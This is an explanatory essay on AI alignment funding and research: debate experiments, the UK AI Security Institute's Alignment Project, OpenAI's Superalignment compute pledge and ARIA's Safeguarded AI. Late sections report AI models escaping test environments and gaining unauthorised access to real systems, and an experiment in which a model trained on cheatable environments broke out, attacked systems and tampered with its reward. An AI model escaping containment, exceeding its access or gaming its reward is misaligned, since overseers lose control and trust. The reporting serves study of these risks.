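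It is less clear how many social scientists OpenAI hired for the positions it advertised. Irving and Christiano had invented debate. Barnes came from DeepMind, where she had been research assistant to the chief scientist, according to the AI risk podcast AXRP (2021). Barnes and colleagues thank Askell for helpful conversations but do not list her among the main researchers.

The experiments revealed two ways for a dishonest debater to win, both summarised in *Cognitive Science*, a later research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). The simpler way is to make an ambiguous claim, wait to see which of its two meanings the opponent attacks, and then insist on the other.

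Barnes and Christiano proposed cross-examination as a remedy. Experimenters can save a copy of an AI debater at each point in the argument, and the opponent can then ask an earlier copy what it meant. That copy has no access to the later argument, so it cannot adjust its answer to fit. Experiments with human debaters can only imitate this method, because nobody can save a copy of a person's state of mind.

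The second problem is the obfuscated argument. A dishonest debater gives a long argument with a flaw somewhere in it, and the honest debater may be sure the conclusion is wrong but unable to find the flaw. This is more serious because it undermines the basic hope that an opponent can expose a lie. Irving and Askell had written that a negative result would be valuable because it would leave time to change the method or try another, and OpenAI now had a negative result. Within two years of the call, people had done paid work on the problem and reported results, but they were mainly the people who had made the call.

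The OpenAI studies that UK AISI cites date from 2020. The work declined, probably in part because the researchers left OpenAI. Irving went to DeepMind, Askell went to Anthropic, and Barnes later founded METR.

Language models had also improved, which may have mattered more. Irving and Askell had proposed using human debaters only until AI systems could argue for themselves. By July 2022 Irving had switched to working with language models. On the AXRP podcast episode *Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving*, he discussed projects to get these models to find flaws in themselves, support their claims with citations, and estimate how uncertain they should be about an answer.

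Obfuscated arguments also gave researchers a reason to return to theory, because more debates between people could confirm the problem but were unlikely to solve it. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, takes a mathematical approach that starts from the premise that checking a solution is easier than finding one.

### Debate experiments outside OpenAI

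Human debates did continue elsewhere. At New York University, Parrish and colleagues found in 2022 that reading a short argument for each answer did not help people answer hard comprehension questions. A second group at the university let debaters argue at greater length and hired skilled ones, recruiting half of the university's debating team. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk about the experiments, describes how two debaters read a story that the judge had not seen and argued for different answers to a question about it. They could show the judge quotations that the experimenters certified as genuine.

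For comparison, they ran sessions with only one expert, called a consultant. The consultant argued for the right answer in half the sessions and the wrong one in the other half, so a judge who guessed or simply believed the consultant would be right half the time. This setup resembles ordinary human feedback because nobody is there to object to what the consultant says. In 2023, Michael and colleagues reported that judges chose the right answer in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies.

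That is encouraging, but it does not settle the problems Barnes and Christiano found. UK AISI points out that the experiments did not use cross-examination. A dishonest debater also has less room to obfuscate when answering a question about a short story than one about science or software.

Other researchers replaced the human debaters with AI systems and kept the human judge, as Irving and Askell had expected would eventually happen. In *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk about one such programme with a collaborator at Anthropic, the speaker credited Irving, Askell and Barnes among the sources of the idea. In Anthropic's version, the judge could be a person, another AI system, or people and AI systems working together, according to *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (2023). If researchers use an AI judge for convenience, the experiment no longer addresses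 the question that Irving and Askell wanted social scientists to answer.

### Irving's institute and its agenda

In July 2025 UK AISI, part of the British government's science and technology department, launched the Alignment Project, a fund for research on making AI systems do what people intend. Irving, by then the institute's chief scientist, spoke for the fund at its launch and called alignment "one of the most urgent and under-resourced challenges of our time". He runs the institute's alignment work with Hilton, a former Treasury official who is its head of alignment.

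The fund's agenda covers eleven areas, including information theory, game theory and cognitive science. An outside reader called it "surprisingly theoretical / broad" in *Notes on UK AISI Alignment Project*. The cognitive science part, which is close to the 2019 call, begins with systematic human error in supervising AI. UK AISI credits the problems listed there to Irving and Askell's early thinking.

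These problems are small enough for a newcomer to start on. An applicant could test whether training improves when raters' more confident judgements count for more, or when several raters discuss an answer before scoring it. Other suggested topics are raters who take longer, who may judge better but produce less training data, and raters with an AI assistant, who may ignore its advice or follow it uncritically. Several of these problems are versions of questions Irving and Askell had asked about training judges and putting them in teams.

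UK AISI also wants people to act out new methods of supervision before AI systems can carry them out. It asks for experiments with human debaters that recover the benefits of cross-examination. Its theorists have a new form of debate meant to deal with obfuscated arguments. Nobody had tested it when the agenda appeared, and the institute suggests trying it with people first. In an online comment to Barnes and a colleague, Irving said that good experimental design is essential if more human experiments are to be informative.

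A third topic goes beyond the 2019 call. If companies let AI systems do research on their own, human auditors will have to check any action that an automatic monitor flags as suspicious. Nearly all of these actions will be harmless, and people find it hard to stay alert for something so rare. UK AISI wants to know how to keep the auditors effective, especially when they are reading unfamiliar code.

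### Where the £27 million came from

The fund started with more than £15 million. The UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* lists the first backers, which included UK AISI, Canada's AI safety institute, the Canadian research organisation CIFAR, and the British public funders UK Research and Innovation and ARIA. Amazon Web Services and Anthropic joined from industry, and Schmidt Sciences from philanthropy. Amazon offered up to £5 million in cloud computing credits, and private investors offered venture capital to anyone who wanted to turn alignment research into a business.

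The British fund was large for the field. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* compared it with the spending of Open Philanthropy, the field's largest philanthropic funder, which had given about $12 million to technical alignment and oversight projects in the previous year. The British fund was larger, although its grants could run for more than a year.

In February 2026 the fund grew to £27 million. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total and nearly half of the new money. Microsoft, the Australian government's AI safety institute and several smaller funders also joined. The fund's agenda cited the call OpenAI had published in 2019, when the company planned to hire the social scientists itself. Mia Glaese, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, now said that alignment needed independent teams with different assumptions and approaches.

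Pooling the money gave applicants one form and one deadline instead of a dozen, and let public bodies share the cost of choosing among applicants. The government did not say how much most partners gave or how much of the total was cash, which makes it harder to work out what an average project received.

### From 800 applications to 60 grants

Researchers had six weeks to apply, from 30 July to 10 September 2025, about as long as the Future of Life Institute had allowed in 2015. The government said it welcomed people who had never worked on the subject. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries.

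The institute scored each application for relevance, feasibility, innovation, how usable the results would be, and the ability of the team. The timetable in UK AISI's *How to apply* allowed one week for this. The institute would have had to score more than 110 applications a day, leaving little time to consider an unfamiliar idea from an unfamiliar applicant, though it may well have taken longer than planned.

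It shortlisted 101 proposals, roughly one in eight. Each shortlisted team then had four weeks to improve its plan and budget with help from a "Research Sponsor" from the institute, before outside experts and a moderation board decided. This stage looks like an improvement on the 2015 competition, in which some applicants could not tell what kinds of research were eligible. A psychologist with a good experiment but a vague idea of how AI training works could get help before the final decision.

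Sixty projects in eight countries won grants, so at most 7.5% of applicants succeeded. Among shortlisted teams, 59% did. The overall success rate fell between those of the Future of Life Institute's first competition and its much more selective second one.

If the whole £27 million went to these 60 projects, the mean grant was £450,000. If that total includes Amazon's £5 million in computing credits, the mean in money was about £370,000. Individual grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million. The four Canadian projects were at the lower end, with $165,000 each for one year and a possible second (Brooks, 2026, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*). A typical British grant could pay for one or two researchers for several years, which many of the 2015 grants could not.

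Winners also got computing resources and access to an expert at the institute throughout the project. A less helpful condition in UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* is that grantees have to spend the money before they can claim it back from the institute, which is easier for a university than for a new nonprofit with no savings.

### How many of the grants answer the 2019 call

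The answer depends on how strictly one reads the call. Irving and Askell wanted social scientists to work on AI safety, especially by running experiments on people's judgement. UK AISI includes economics and cognitive science among the fields it funded, but social scientists lead only one of the three projects it chose to describe. In that project, the economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are using the theory of incentives and information to study how to align and control AI systems. They plan, for example, to model what happens when an AI system adapts to its user's preferences over time, or when its designers make it forget things. The subject is new for social scientists, but the work is theoretical and involves no debaters or judges.

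The other two projects are less closely related to the 2019 call. LawZero, a nonprofit that Yoshua Bengio founded, is building an AI system in which one part proposes hypotheses and another checks them. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are trying to make the outcome of AI training more predictable.

Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* reports two more grants, both to teams at Stanford. One funds a mathematical model of how training goes wrong. The other funds a project, led by the statistician John Duchi, on what data an AI system needs to reflect people's honest preferences. Duchi's question is close to Irving and Askell's because it concerns the gap between what people tell an AI system and what they want.

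Of these five projects, one brings in social scientists, another studies the quality of human preferences, and none is described as an experiment with people in the roles of AI systems. Five out of 60 is too small a sample to estimate how common such projects are across the fund, and UK AISI picked three of the five to show variety. Some of the other 55 may well be what Irving and Askell had in mind. But the fund covers eleven research areas, so it was unlikely to give more than a small share of its grants to one of them.

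### The second round

The government and UK AISI both promised a second round for summer 2026, and in March the institute still expected one, according to its website. By August, UK AISI had changed the notice on *The Alignment Project* to say that applications were closed and that it was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", though it expected to offer other academic grants. It gave no reason for the change.

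This matters most to people who were new to the subject. A psychologist who heard about the fund from a colleague in February might reasonably have spent the spring preparing a proposal, and then had nowhere obvious to send it by August. It is too early to judge the fund by its results. The first round's winners have had only a few months since the announcement, which is barely enough time to hire an assistant, get ethics approval and recruit participants.

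### Why the idea came back

UK AISI needed money to pay for 60 projects, but money does not explain why human judgement was on the agenda. OpenAI had money for the same research in 2019, and the work there dwindled anyway. The Alignment Project's backers were paying for alignment research in general, and there is no sign that any of them asked for social scientists.

Irving's position better explains the choice of subject. UK AISI credits his and Askell's paper as the inspiration for one list of problems and twice recommends it as further reading. The institute also says in *The Alignment Project by UK AISI* that some areas have more detail largely because its own teams or their collaborators had worked on them, and gives debate as an example. Under another chief scientist, the fund might still have supported research on human supervision, but it probably would have included less about debate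 and recommended a different paper.

The argument had also become stronger. In 2019, the worry that AI systems would know more than the people judging them was mostly about the future. By 2025, UK AISI could give the everyday example of a person rating code without being able to tell whether it will run. A reader who had never heard of Irving could find that persuasive. It is hard to say how much this influenced the institute, because Irving was both the argument's author and the person best placed to make it there.

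Researchers at New York University who did not work for Irving ran human debates two years before the fund existed, which is the best evidence that the argument could persuade people by itself. But they were drawn to debate as a method of supervising AI. Psychologists and other social scientists did not take up the broader request to make AI safety part of their own work until a funder would pay them to do it.

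## OpenAI's Superalignment team and its compute pledge

OpenAI's £5.6 million for the UK fund pays for research by outsiders, but in July 2023 the company had made a much larger promise to its own Superalignment team. The team had four years to work out how people could control AI systems far smarter than themselves, and OpenAI pledged a fifth of the compute it had "secured to date". Ten months later the team's two leaders resigned and OpenAI dissolved it. People who knew the team's work say it never got close to a fifth. OpenAI says it never meant the pledge for one team alone.

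### An automated researcher in four years

Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, who led the team, set out their plan in OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023). They shared Irving and Askell's worry that human feedback becomes less reliable as AI systems improve. They wanted to build an AI system roughly as good at alignment research as a human researcher, then use vast amounts of compute to scale up its work so that it could help align more capable systems.

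People would first have to trust this automated researcher. The team planned to have AI systems help people evaluate work too difficult to judge unaided, and to study how models behave on tasks that nobody can supervise. The team would also automate the search for bad behaviour and for signs of problems inside a model, and deliberately train some misaligned models to check that its methods caught them.

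As a research call, the Superalignment announcement was much stronger than the 2015 open letter because it divided the problem into parts and put people with standing in the company in charge. Sutskever was a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist. Leike had run its alignment team, most of which moved with him, according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). They also invited machine-learning researchers who had never worked on alignment to apply. Leike said at the time that 20% of compute "is not a small amount".

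### What a fifth of the compute could mean

OpenAI promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". The Words "to date" fix the amount at a fifth of what the company had secured by July 2023, leaving out any processors it ordered later. A South China Morning Post headline said the project would use a fifth of OpenAI's compute, but gave no date. The Decoder's *OpenAI launches new team to tackle superintelligence alignment* was closer to the pledge's wording, describing the amount as a fifth of "today's" compute.

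The team also never found out how quickly OpenAI would hand over the compute, according to a source familiar with its work cited in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024). The promise could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year for three years and most of it in the fourth.

As a made-up example, suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of compute a year by July 2023, and its total compute then doubled every year. The table shows the share of the total the team would get under each of these readings.

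| Year | Company's total | 20 units every year | 5 units every year | 1 unit a year, then 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20% | 5% | 1% |
| 2 | 200 | 10% | 2.5% | 0.5% |
| 3 | 400 | 5% | 1.3% | 0.3% |
| 4 | 800 | 2.5% | 0.6% | 2.1% |
| All four | 1,500 | 5.3% | 1.3% | 1.3% |

Taken literally, the newspaper headline promised the team a fifth of each year's total, or 300 units over the four years. That is fifteen times the 20 units the team gets under the two least generous readings.

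Saving most of the compute for the last year could have made sense, because the team planned to use vast amounts of it only once the automated researcher existed. A new team also needs time to find out which experiments are worth running at scale. But the team would have had to last until the fourth year to use most of the compute.

### The first paper and the outside grants

In December 2023 the team released a paper on experiments in which a less powerful AI model supervised a more powerful one. The weaker model stood in for human supervisors because there was no superhuman system for people to supervise. The experiments tested whether the stronger model would learn what its supervisor intended or just copy its supervisor's mistakes. Kahn describes them as successful. The team therefore followed through on the call within five months, which is faster than for most research calls.

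In *Superalignment Fast Grants*, OpenAI also announced $10 million for outside research on topics including weaker models supervising stronger ones, interpretability, and using AI systems to help people check other AI systems. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, was OpenAI's partner in the programme.

The grant terms were generous compared with those of earlier competitions. Academic groups, nonprofits and individuals could apply for $100,000 to $2 million, according to the University of Nairobi's *Super alignment Fast Grants*, a notice to its researchers. Graduate students could get $150,000 for a year, half as a stipend and half for compute and research costs. Applicants didn't need experience in alignment research, and OpenAI promised an answer within four weeks of the 18 February 2024 deadline.

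Oxford's Department of Engineering Science won one of the grants. The University of Oxford's *Oxford Engineers Secure Prestigious OpenAI Grant for AI research* (2024) gives the acceptance rate as below 2%, lower than in either of the Future of Life Institute's rounds or the British fund. If the average grant was $200,000, OpenAI chose 50 winners from more than 2,500 applications and had only four weeks to read them, which is very little time for that many.

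If OpenAI kept to its schedule, successful applicants heard by mid-March, about two months before the team whose research agenda they had applied to join was disbanded. Students who received a fellowship knew how much money they had for compute that year, but the team did not know how much it would have.

### Refused requests for processors

About half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that it had no separate allocation and received a share of OpenAI's ordinary compute budget, which the company reassesses every quarter. Between budget meetings, researchers could ask for extra capacity, known as "flex" compute. Executives routinely refused the team's requests, even though its total use never came near 20%. Bob McGrew, the vice-president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was involved in the decisions. One source said the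 shortage held back the team's more ambitious ideas. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn.

Most of Kahn's sources thought the problem got worse after November 2023. That month Sutskever, then on OpenAI's board, voted to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman. The staff rebelled, Altman returned, and Sutskever never came back to work, although he did not formally leave until May 2024. The sources said he was the only member of the team with enough influence in the company to win arguments about the team's compute. But one source said the team had been short of compute from the start. If so, the quarrel over Altman can explain only part of the shortage.

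Sutskever and Leike announced their departures within days of each other in May 2024. Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI told the roughly 25 remaining staff that it was disbanding the team and would move them elsewhere in the company. At least six other safety researchers had left OpenAI in the preceding months.

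Almost two years later, in April 2026, the New Yorker published an investigation of Altman by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz that included an estimate of the shortfall. Semafor summarised the main findings in *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026), and the blogger thezvi quotes the passages on Superalignment in *OpenAI #16*. In those passages, four people who worked on or closely with the team put its actual share at 1% to 2% of the company's compute. A researcher on the team said most of this was on OpenAI's oldest cluster, with the worst chips. The researchers believed that OpenAI kept better hardware for work that made money, which the company disputes.

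The same passages value the promised compute at potentially more than a billion dollars. Leike told the New Yorker that the pledge had been "a pretty effective retention tool". He had complained to Murati about the compute shortage, and she reportedly told him to stop pressing because the commitment had never been realistic.

The two investigations may not be independent, because nearly all the sources were anonymous and some may have spoken to both Kahn and the New Yorker. The sources may also have been angry about how the team ended, but they were taking a risk by talking, and Leike made his complaint under his own name.

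The New Yorker's percentage also has a different base from the pledge. If OpenAI's total compute had doubled since July 2023, 1% to 2% of the new total would equal 2% to 4% of the old one. That is far below 20%, but not far below the 5% due each year under the second reading in the table. OpenAI could in principle have been close to schedule under that reading, which it had never explained to the team. Murati's reported answer makes this unlikely, because she would presumably have told Leike if she believed the company was on schedule.

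### OpenAI's reply

In July 2024 five US senators, including Brian Schatz of Hawaii, asked OpenAI whether it would honour the pledge. They also asked what steps it was taking to do so or, if it would not, what percentage of its compute went to safety research (*Letter to OpenAI*, published by Schatz's office).

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, answered that the company would keep its promise to allocate 20% of its computing resources to safety-related research over multiple years, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says dedicated to safety in letter to US lawmakers* (2024). He wrote that the company had always intended the commitment for safety work in general, not for a specific team. Altman made the same point in a post quoted in NDTV's *OpenAI says dedicated to safety in letter to US lawmakers*, describing the 20% as for "safety efforts across the entire company". Neither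 man said how much compute OpenAI had used so far.

The original announcement partly supports this reply. OpenAI had dedicated the compute to "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment", and it expected many teams to contribute. If another OpenAI team had tested one of Superalignment's methods on a larger model, the compute it used could fairly have counted towards the 20%.

But Kwon and Altman widened the pledge much further than that. The announcement opened by presenting the new team and the compute together in one sentence, as parts of the same effort. It also described OpenAI's work on the safety of current models, including misuse, bias and disinformation, as additional to the new team's work. Research on controlling superhuman systems is a small part of "safety efforts across the entire company", which could also include checking whether ChatGPT gives out dangerous instructions.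 OpenAI could meet the wider promise largely with work it had to do anyway to sell its products.

It is harder to show that OpenAI strictly broke its pledge, because the four years run until July 2027 and the announcement doesn't prevent the company from spending most of the compute at the end. But OpenAI clearly failed to give the team the support that a researcher reading the announcement in 2023 would have expected.

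### Who controlled the compute

Superalignment could choose its experiments and recruit people to run them, but executives decided how many processors it got. They reviewed that decision every quarter, so over the four years of the pledge the team would have had to compete for processors about sixteen times with products that earned money and with the training of new models. This made Sutskever's influence more valuable than the written pledge, and the team had nothing to replace it with when he stopped coming to work.

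The publicity gave the team little protection, because outsiders could not see the budget. Insiders could, but under OpenAI's exit agreements, departing staff risked losing their equity if they criticised the company. Altman said he had not known about that provision and that OpenAI had never enforced it, but some of Kahn's sources still cited their equity as a reason for staying anonymous. A promise of a set number of processor-hours each quarter, with published usage figures, would have been much easier to check and harder for executives to dismiss later as unrealistic.

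OpenAI's leaders may also have changed their minds about the research. After Leike resigned, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, put more emphasis on testing models under development than on theoretical ways to make future ones safe. This view is defensible, and it would be a reason both to give a team like Superalignment less compute and to withdraw the pledge openly.

Later that month OpenAI announced a Safety and Security Committee led by Altman. Morris (2024), in *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees*, described it as a new team with the same charge. That seems too generous, because the committee's first job was to review OpenAI's processes and policies, which does not require a fifth of the company's processors.

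### What moved staff and schedules in 2026

Two years later, OpenAI did hold up some of its most valuable work for safety reasons. In July 2026, during a test of their hacking skills, its models escaped their isolated test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and code. On 7 August, an unreleased model called Astra did so well in internal tests that OpenAI could not rule out a "critical" level of cyber risk (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*).

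OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and put its largest planned training run on hold. A significant number of research workloads involving Astra or cyber skills stayed paused until they could meet a tougher security standard, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In November, OpenAI acknowledged in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its new safety requirements were slowing releases, and gave GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model it had held back.

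OpenAI also introduced a monitoring system that adds about 20% to the compute needed for the work it covers. The figure's similarity to the 2023 pledge is a coincidence, and it applies only to the riskiest work. But this time the safety compute was allocated together with the work itself, whereas Superalignment had to request processors separately, which made it easy for executives to refuse.

On 30 July Anthropic reported three incidents of its own, in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The models were running without their usual cyber safeguards for testing, and a mistake in an outside partner's test environment had left them connected to the internet. Anthropic then paused outside cyber tests of unreleased models, and briefly paused its own cyber tests too. For several weeks it also paused the riskier reinforcement learning environments, the tasks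 a model practises on during training.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) describes these measures and a much larger reassignment of staff. The company had moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Some researchers left model training to work on safeguards and security, and the product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict exit criteria before its members could return to their old jobs.

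Anthropic began the effort in early April, so it was not a response to the incidents, which Anthropic uncovered in an investigation that started in July. Most teams had met their exit criteria by early summer. The security team had concluded that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences. Anthropic's new model, Mythos, was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, and staff were using autonomous AI agents on a scale the existing monitoring could not handle.

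Also in April, Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month because it was producing them faster than it could check them. It found problems in more than 10% of those in use, including tasks that a model could pass by cheating.

All this comes from Anthropic's own account, which doesn't give the total number of product engineers, so it is hard to tell how big a sacrifice it was to move 150 of them. Anthropic moved many people quickly, but it admits that the effort overlooked tests of its models, especially those run by outside partners, and the July incidents came from those tests.

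Unlike Superalignment, the security team had the authority to put its work ahead of other projects, including research. Its task was also easier to justify to a company, because a stolen model would hurt Anthropic directly and perhaps soon, whereas Superalignment was preparing for systems that did not exist. Engineers can finish closing off a computing cluster from the internet and return to their previous work, but nobody could have defined a similar end point for aligning superhuman AI. The events of 2026 are therefore only weak evidence that companies would now support a long research programme better than OpenAI did.

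Anthropic's response did produce some research. To find out what flawed training environments do to a model, its researchers deliberately trained one on 80 environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, this model broke out of its test environment, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward. The experiment closely resembles the last part of Superalignment's plan. Delaney and colleagues had found only one paper in this category from the three leading companies by mid-2024.

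OpenAI kept reorganizing its safety staff. In 2024 it created a mission alignment team to promote its stated aim of making advanced AI benefit everyone, and it later moved the team's seven members to other jobs, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that the company had also broken up its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, and had made senior staff in separate teams responsible for areas such as biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI denied disbanding the team, according to Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026).

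There is a reasonable case for spreading such work across teams. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* points out that a central team's warnings may go unheeded, and that specialists who sit with the engineers are closer to the models they assess. But spreading the work out makes it even harder for outsiders to tell how much a company spends on safety. Superalignment's compute shortfall came to light because OpenAI had made its promise to a single team, whose members could compare what they were promised with what they received.

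## ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

David Dalrymple, who goes by "davidad", had a plan as ambitious as Superalignment's and got control of a budget to carry it out. He proposed that powerful AI systems should act only where someone has proved, using a mathematical model of the world, that the result will be safe. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), one of the Alignment Project's backers, made him a programme director and gave the programme £59 million. In late 2025 ARIA cancelled the largest grant it had planned. By mid-2026 the programme had a new director and was concentrating on cybersecurity.

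### Proofs about a modelled world

Dalrymple is a software engineer who worked at Twitter and helped invent the cryptocurrency Filecoin. He first wrote down the plan in 2022 and expected it to take five to ten years. He recalled in The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*, a July 2026 podcast interview, that many people thought this was far too optimistic and one guessed 30 to 60 years.

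His complaint about ordinary safety testing was that testers can try only a limited number of questions. If none of them gets a dangerous answer, the testers still know little about the questions they didn't try. A proof can cover every situation within stated limits. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's founding document or "thesis", described what such a proof needs:

1. A world model is a mathematical description of the part of the world that the AI system affects. People have to be able to read it and check it.
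2. A specification says what must not happen and how unlikely it has to be. Dalrymple's sample specification allows less than a one in 10,000 chance that the AI system harms someone who would have been fine if it had done nothing.
3. A verifier is a program that checks a proof that the AI system, acting in the modelled world, meets the specification.

As a made-up example, suppose a neural network controls the valve that fills a farm's 1,000-litre water tank. In the world model, water flows in at up to 50 litres a minute, the gauge is accurate to within 5 litres, and the valve takes up to a minute to close. The model also includes a one in 20,000 chance that the valve jams open in any year. The specification allows a one in 10,000 chance of an overflow in a year.

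The proof shows that the network starts to close the valve as soon as the gauge reads 900 litres. The tank may hold as much as 905 litres by then, and at most another 50 can flow in, so the level stops at or below 955. Only a jammed valve can cause an overflow, and jams are rare enough to meet the specification.

Finding a proof like this for a real power grid would be very hard, but checking each step is much easier. A powerful AI system that nobody trusts can therefore write the proof, as long as the verifier is simple and reliable. Dalrymple also wanted AI systems to help draft the world model, with people auditing every change. He called the whole arrangement a "gatekeeper".

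Some AI systems are too complicated to prove much about in advance. For these, the verifier can check each action just before it takes effect. If the check fails or takes too long, a simpler backup controller takes over, which in the example would close the valve.

Dalrymple ultimately hoped that governments and companies would agree to use the most powerful AI only inside such safeguards. In his simplified game-theory model, they could have reason to agree if the method was ready within 15 years and delivered more than 5% of the value of unrestricted AI along the way.

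### What a programme director does

Amin and Wichers describe ARIA as a British version of DARPA in *Dominic Cummings’ "moonshot" agency awarded £52m to US tech firms*. A programme director writes the thesis, divides the work into parts, chooses teams for each part and can later stop or redirect the work. This combines open-call and active grantmaking, because researchers answer public invitations to build parts of one large project that the director already has in mind.

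The director has help and works within some limits. Yoshua Bengio became Safeguarded AI's scientific director, according to ARIA (2024). Outside evaluators help assess proposals, and anyone with a conflict of interest must stay out of the decision. Some contracts include a date on which ARIA can end them early. Dalrymple expected to supervise the theorists especially closely and thought they might need to change problems every quarter or even every month.

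ARIA's freedom to spend has critics. In an investigation with the Guardian, Amin and Wichers found that the agency had given more than £50 million to US technology companies and venture capital projects. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, said it was unclear how this met the agency's legal aims. ARIA replied that over 80% of its funding goes to teams based in the UK. The investigation covered ARIA as a whole, but the concern is relevant to any programme whose director can redirect millions of pounds after a few conversations, as Dalrymple later did.

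### Three technical areas, each with its own calls

Dalrymple designed each technical area to answer a particular objection from sceptics. One objection is that nobody can formally define what it means for a system to be safe in the real world. The tooling area was meant to answer this with a language for models, specifications and proofs, and supporting software.

A second objection is that even if safety can be specified, AI systems that provably meet a specification will never be competitive. To answer this, the machine-learning area was to train some that beat existing methods, at least in simulation. The last objection is that nobody would use such systems, so the applications area was to put some to work in industries such as energy.

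| Part of the programme | Money announced | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Tooling: theory | £3.5 million | ARIA funded 22 projects |
| Tooling: software and user interfaces | £14.2 million for three to six teams | Teams are due to finish in 2027 |
| Machine learning | £18 million for one non-profit | ARIA cancelled it in 2025 |
| Applications, first phase | No total found | Nine teams won funding |
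| Applications, second phase | No total found | ARIA dropped the planned call in 2026 |
| Cybersecurity | £22 million | ARIA funded eight projects in 2026 |

ARIA opened the theory call in April 2024, two months after Dalrymple published the thesis, and put £3.5 million into it (ARIA, 2024). Dalrymple had meant to leave applications until last but moved them to second after readers commented on the thesis, so that users' needs could influence the tools. By April 2025 nine application teams had funding, two of them led from Oxford (University of Oxford, *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI*, 2025). A further call invited social scientists and lawyers to work on who should decide which risks are acceptable.

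According to Innovate UK Business Connect's *Safeguarded AI*, the software and interface teams had 27 to 30 months, with a decision after the first 12 on whether to continue.

The 22 theory projects in ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* include groups at Oxford, Edinburgh, Pisa and Tallinn as well as two independent researchers. If they shared the whole £3.5 million, the average grant was about £160,000, close to the average in the Future of Life Institute's 2015 competition. Unlike the Institute, ARIA asked all its winners to contribute to a single document, about as long as a dissertation, defining the programme's mathematical languages.

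Some winners could still have relabelled work they were doing anyway, as Open Philanthropy feared with the 2015 grants. Titles such as "Monoidal Coalgebraic Metrics" sound like pure mathematics that someone might pursue without any interest in AI. But a director who needs every piece to fit into one document is more likely to notice relabelled work than a funder who receives 37 unconnected reports.

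### The organisation that never opened

Dalrymple thought the machine-learning work, if successful, would also make AI easier to misuse, so he wanted it done in secret, under a board whose only duty was to the public. Few existing institutions work like that, so ARIA planned to fund a new one.

Phase 1 of the competition opened on 2 April 2025, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025), and paid for up to five teams to spend three and a half months developing full proposals. On 25 June ARIA opened the main competition to everyone, including those teams. The winner would receive a single £18 million grant, almost a third of the programme's budget. Companies and universities could not host the work, but they could set up a separate non-profit to do so. Applicants had to submit a 30-to-50-page proposal by 1 October and show that other funders would add at least £3.6 million. ARIA also hoped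 to see letters from the people the applicants planned to hire. The winner would have had from early 2026 to the end of 2027 to do the research.

ARIA stopped the competition shortly before the deadline. Dalrymple described how it happened in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (28 November 2025). He mentioned to Nora Ammann, the programme's technical specialist, and ARIA's chief technology officer that they would probably choose nobody. The technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple had not realised he could do that. He quickly agreed, and so did the chief executive when they called him.

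He cited the speed of AI progress as the reason. The last four or five leading models had all been more capable than he expected, and METR's measurements showed the same thing. He now thought AI companies would soon develop many of the abilities the new organisation was supposed to work on, making a separate team much less valuable.

This argument is persuasive for some of the planned work, such as finding formal proofs, where AI systems were already making rapid progress. It is less persuasive for training controllers that a verifier can check, since a company that sells chatbots has no obvious reason to train them.

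A shortage of suitable applicants may also have played a part. Dalrymple had asked in his thesis whether the programme would attract strong enough people to the UK. The conditions were also demanding, since a team had to found a secure non-profit, raise millions of pounds and recruit leading researchers for a two-year grant. Dalrymple said he expected to choose nobody, but he did not say how good he thought the applications would be.

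The cancellation was hard on applicants, who must have done most of the work on their proposals by then. ARIA had paid the Phase 1 teams for their time, but anyone else preparing a proposal had worked unpaid.

It also left the programme's software teams without a first customer or a future maintainer for their tools. Under ARIA's timetable, the new organisation was due to approve the teams' requirements in May 2026 and take over their code in autumn 2027. In 2026 the programme was still working out who would maintain the tools.

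### From power grids to secure software

In 2026 Dalrymple became a technical advisor and Ammann took over as director. ARIA also dropped the second phase of applications, which was meant to produce working products in two to four industries. It let the nine first-phase teams finish their projects and said it might extend a few.

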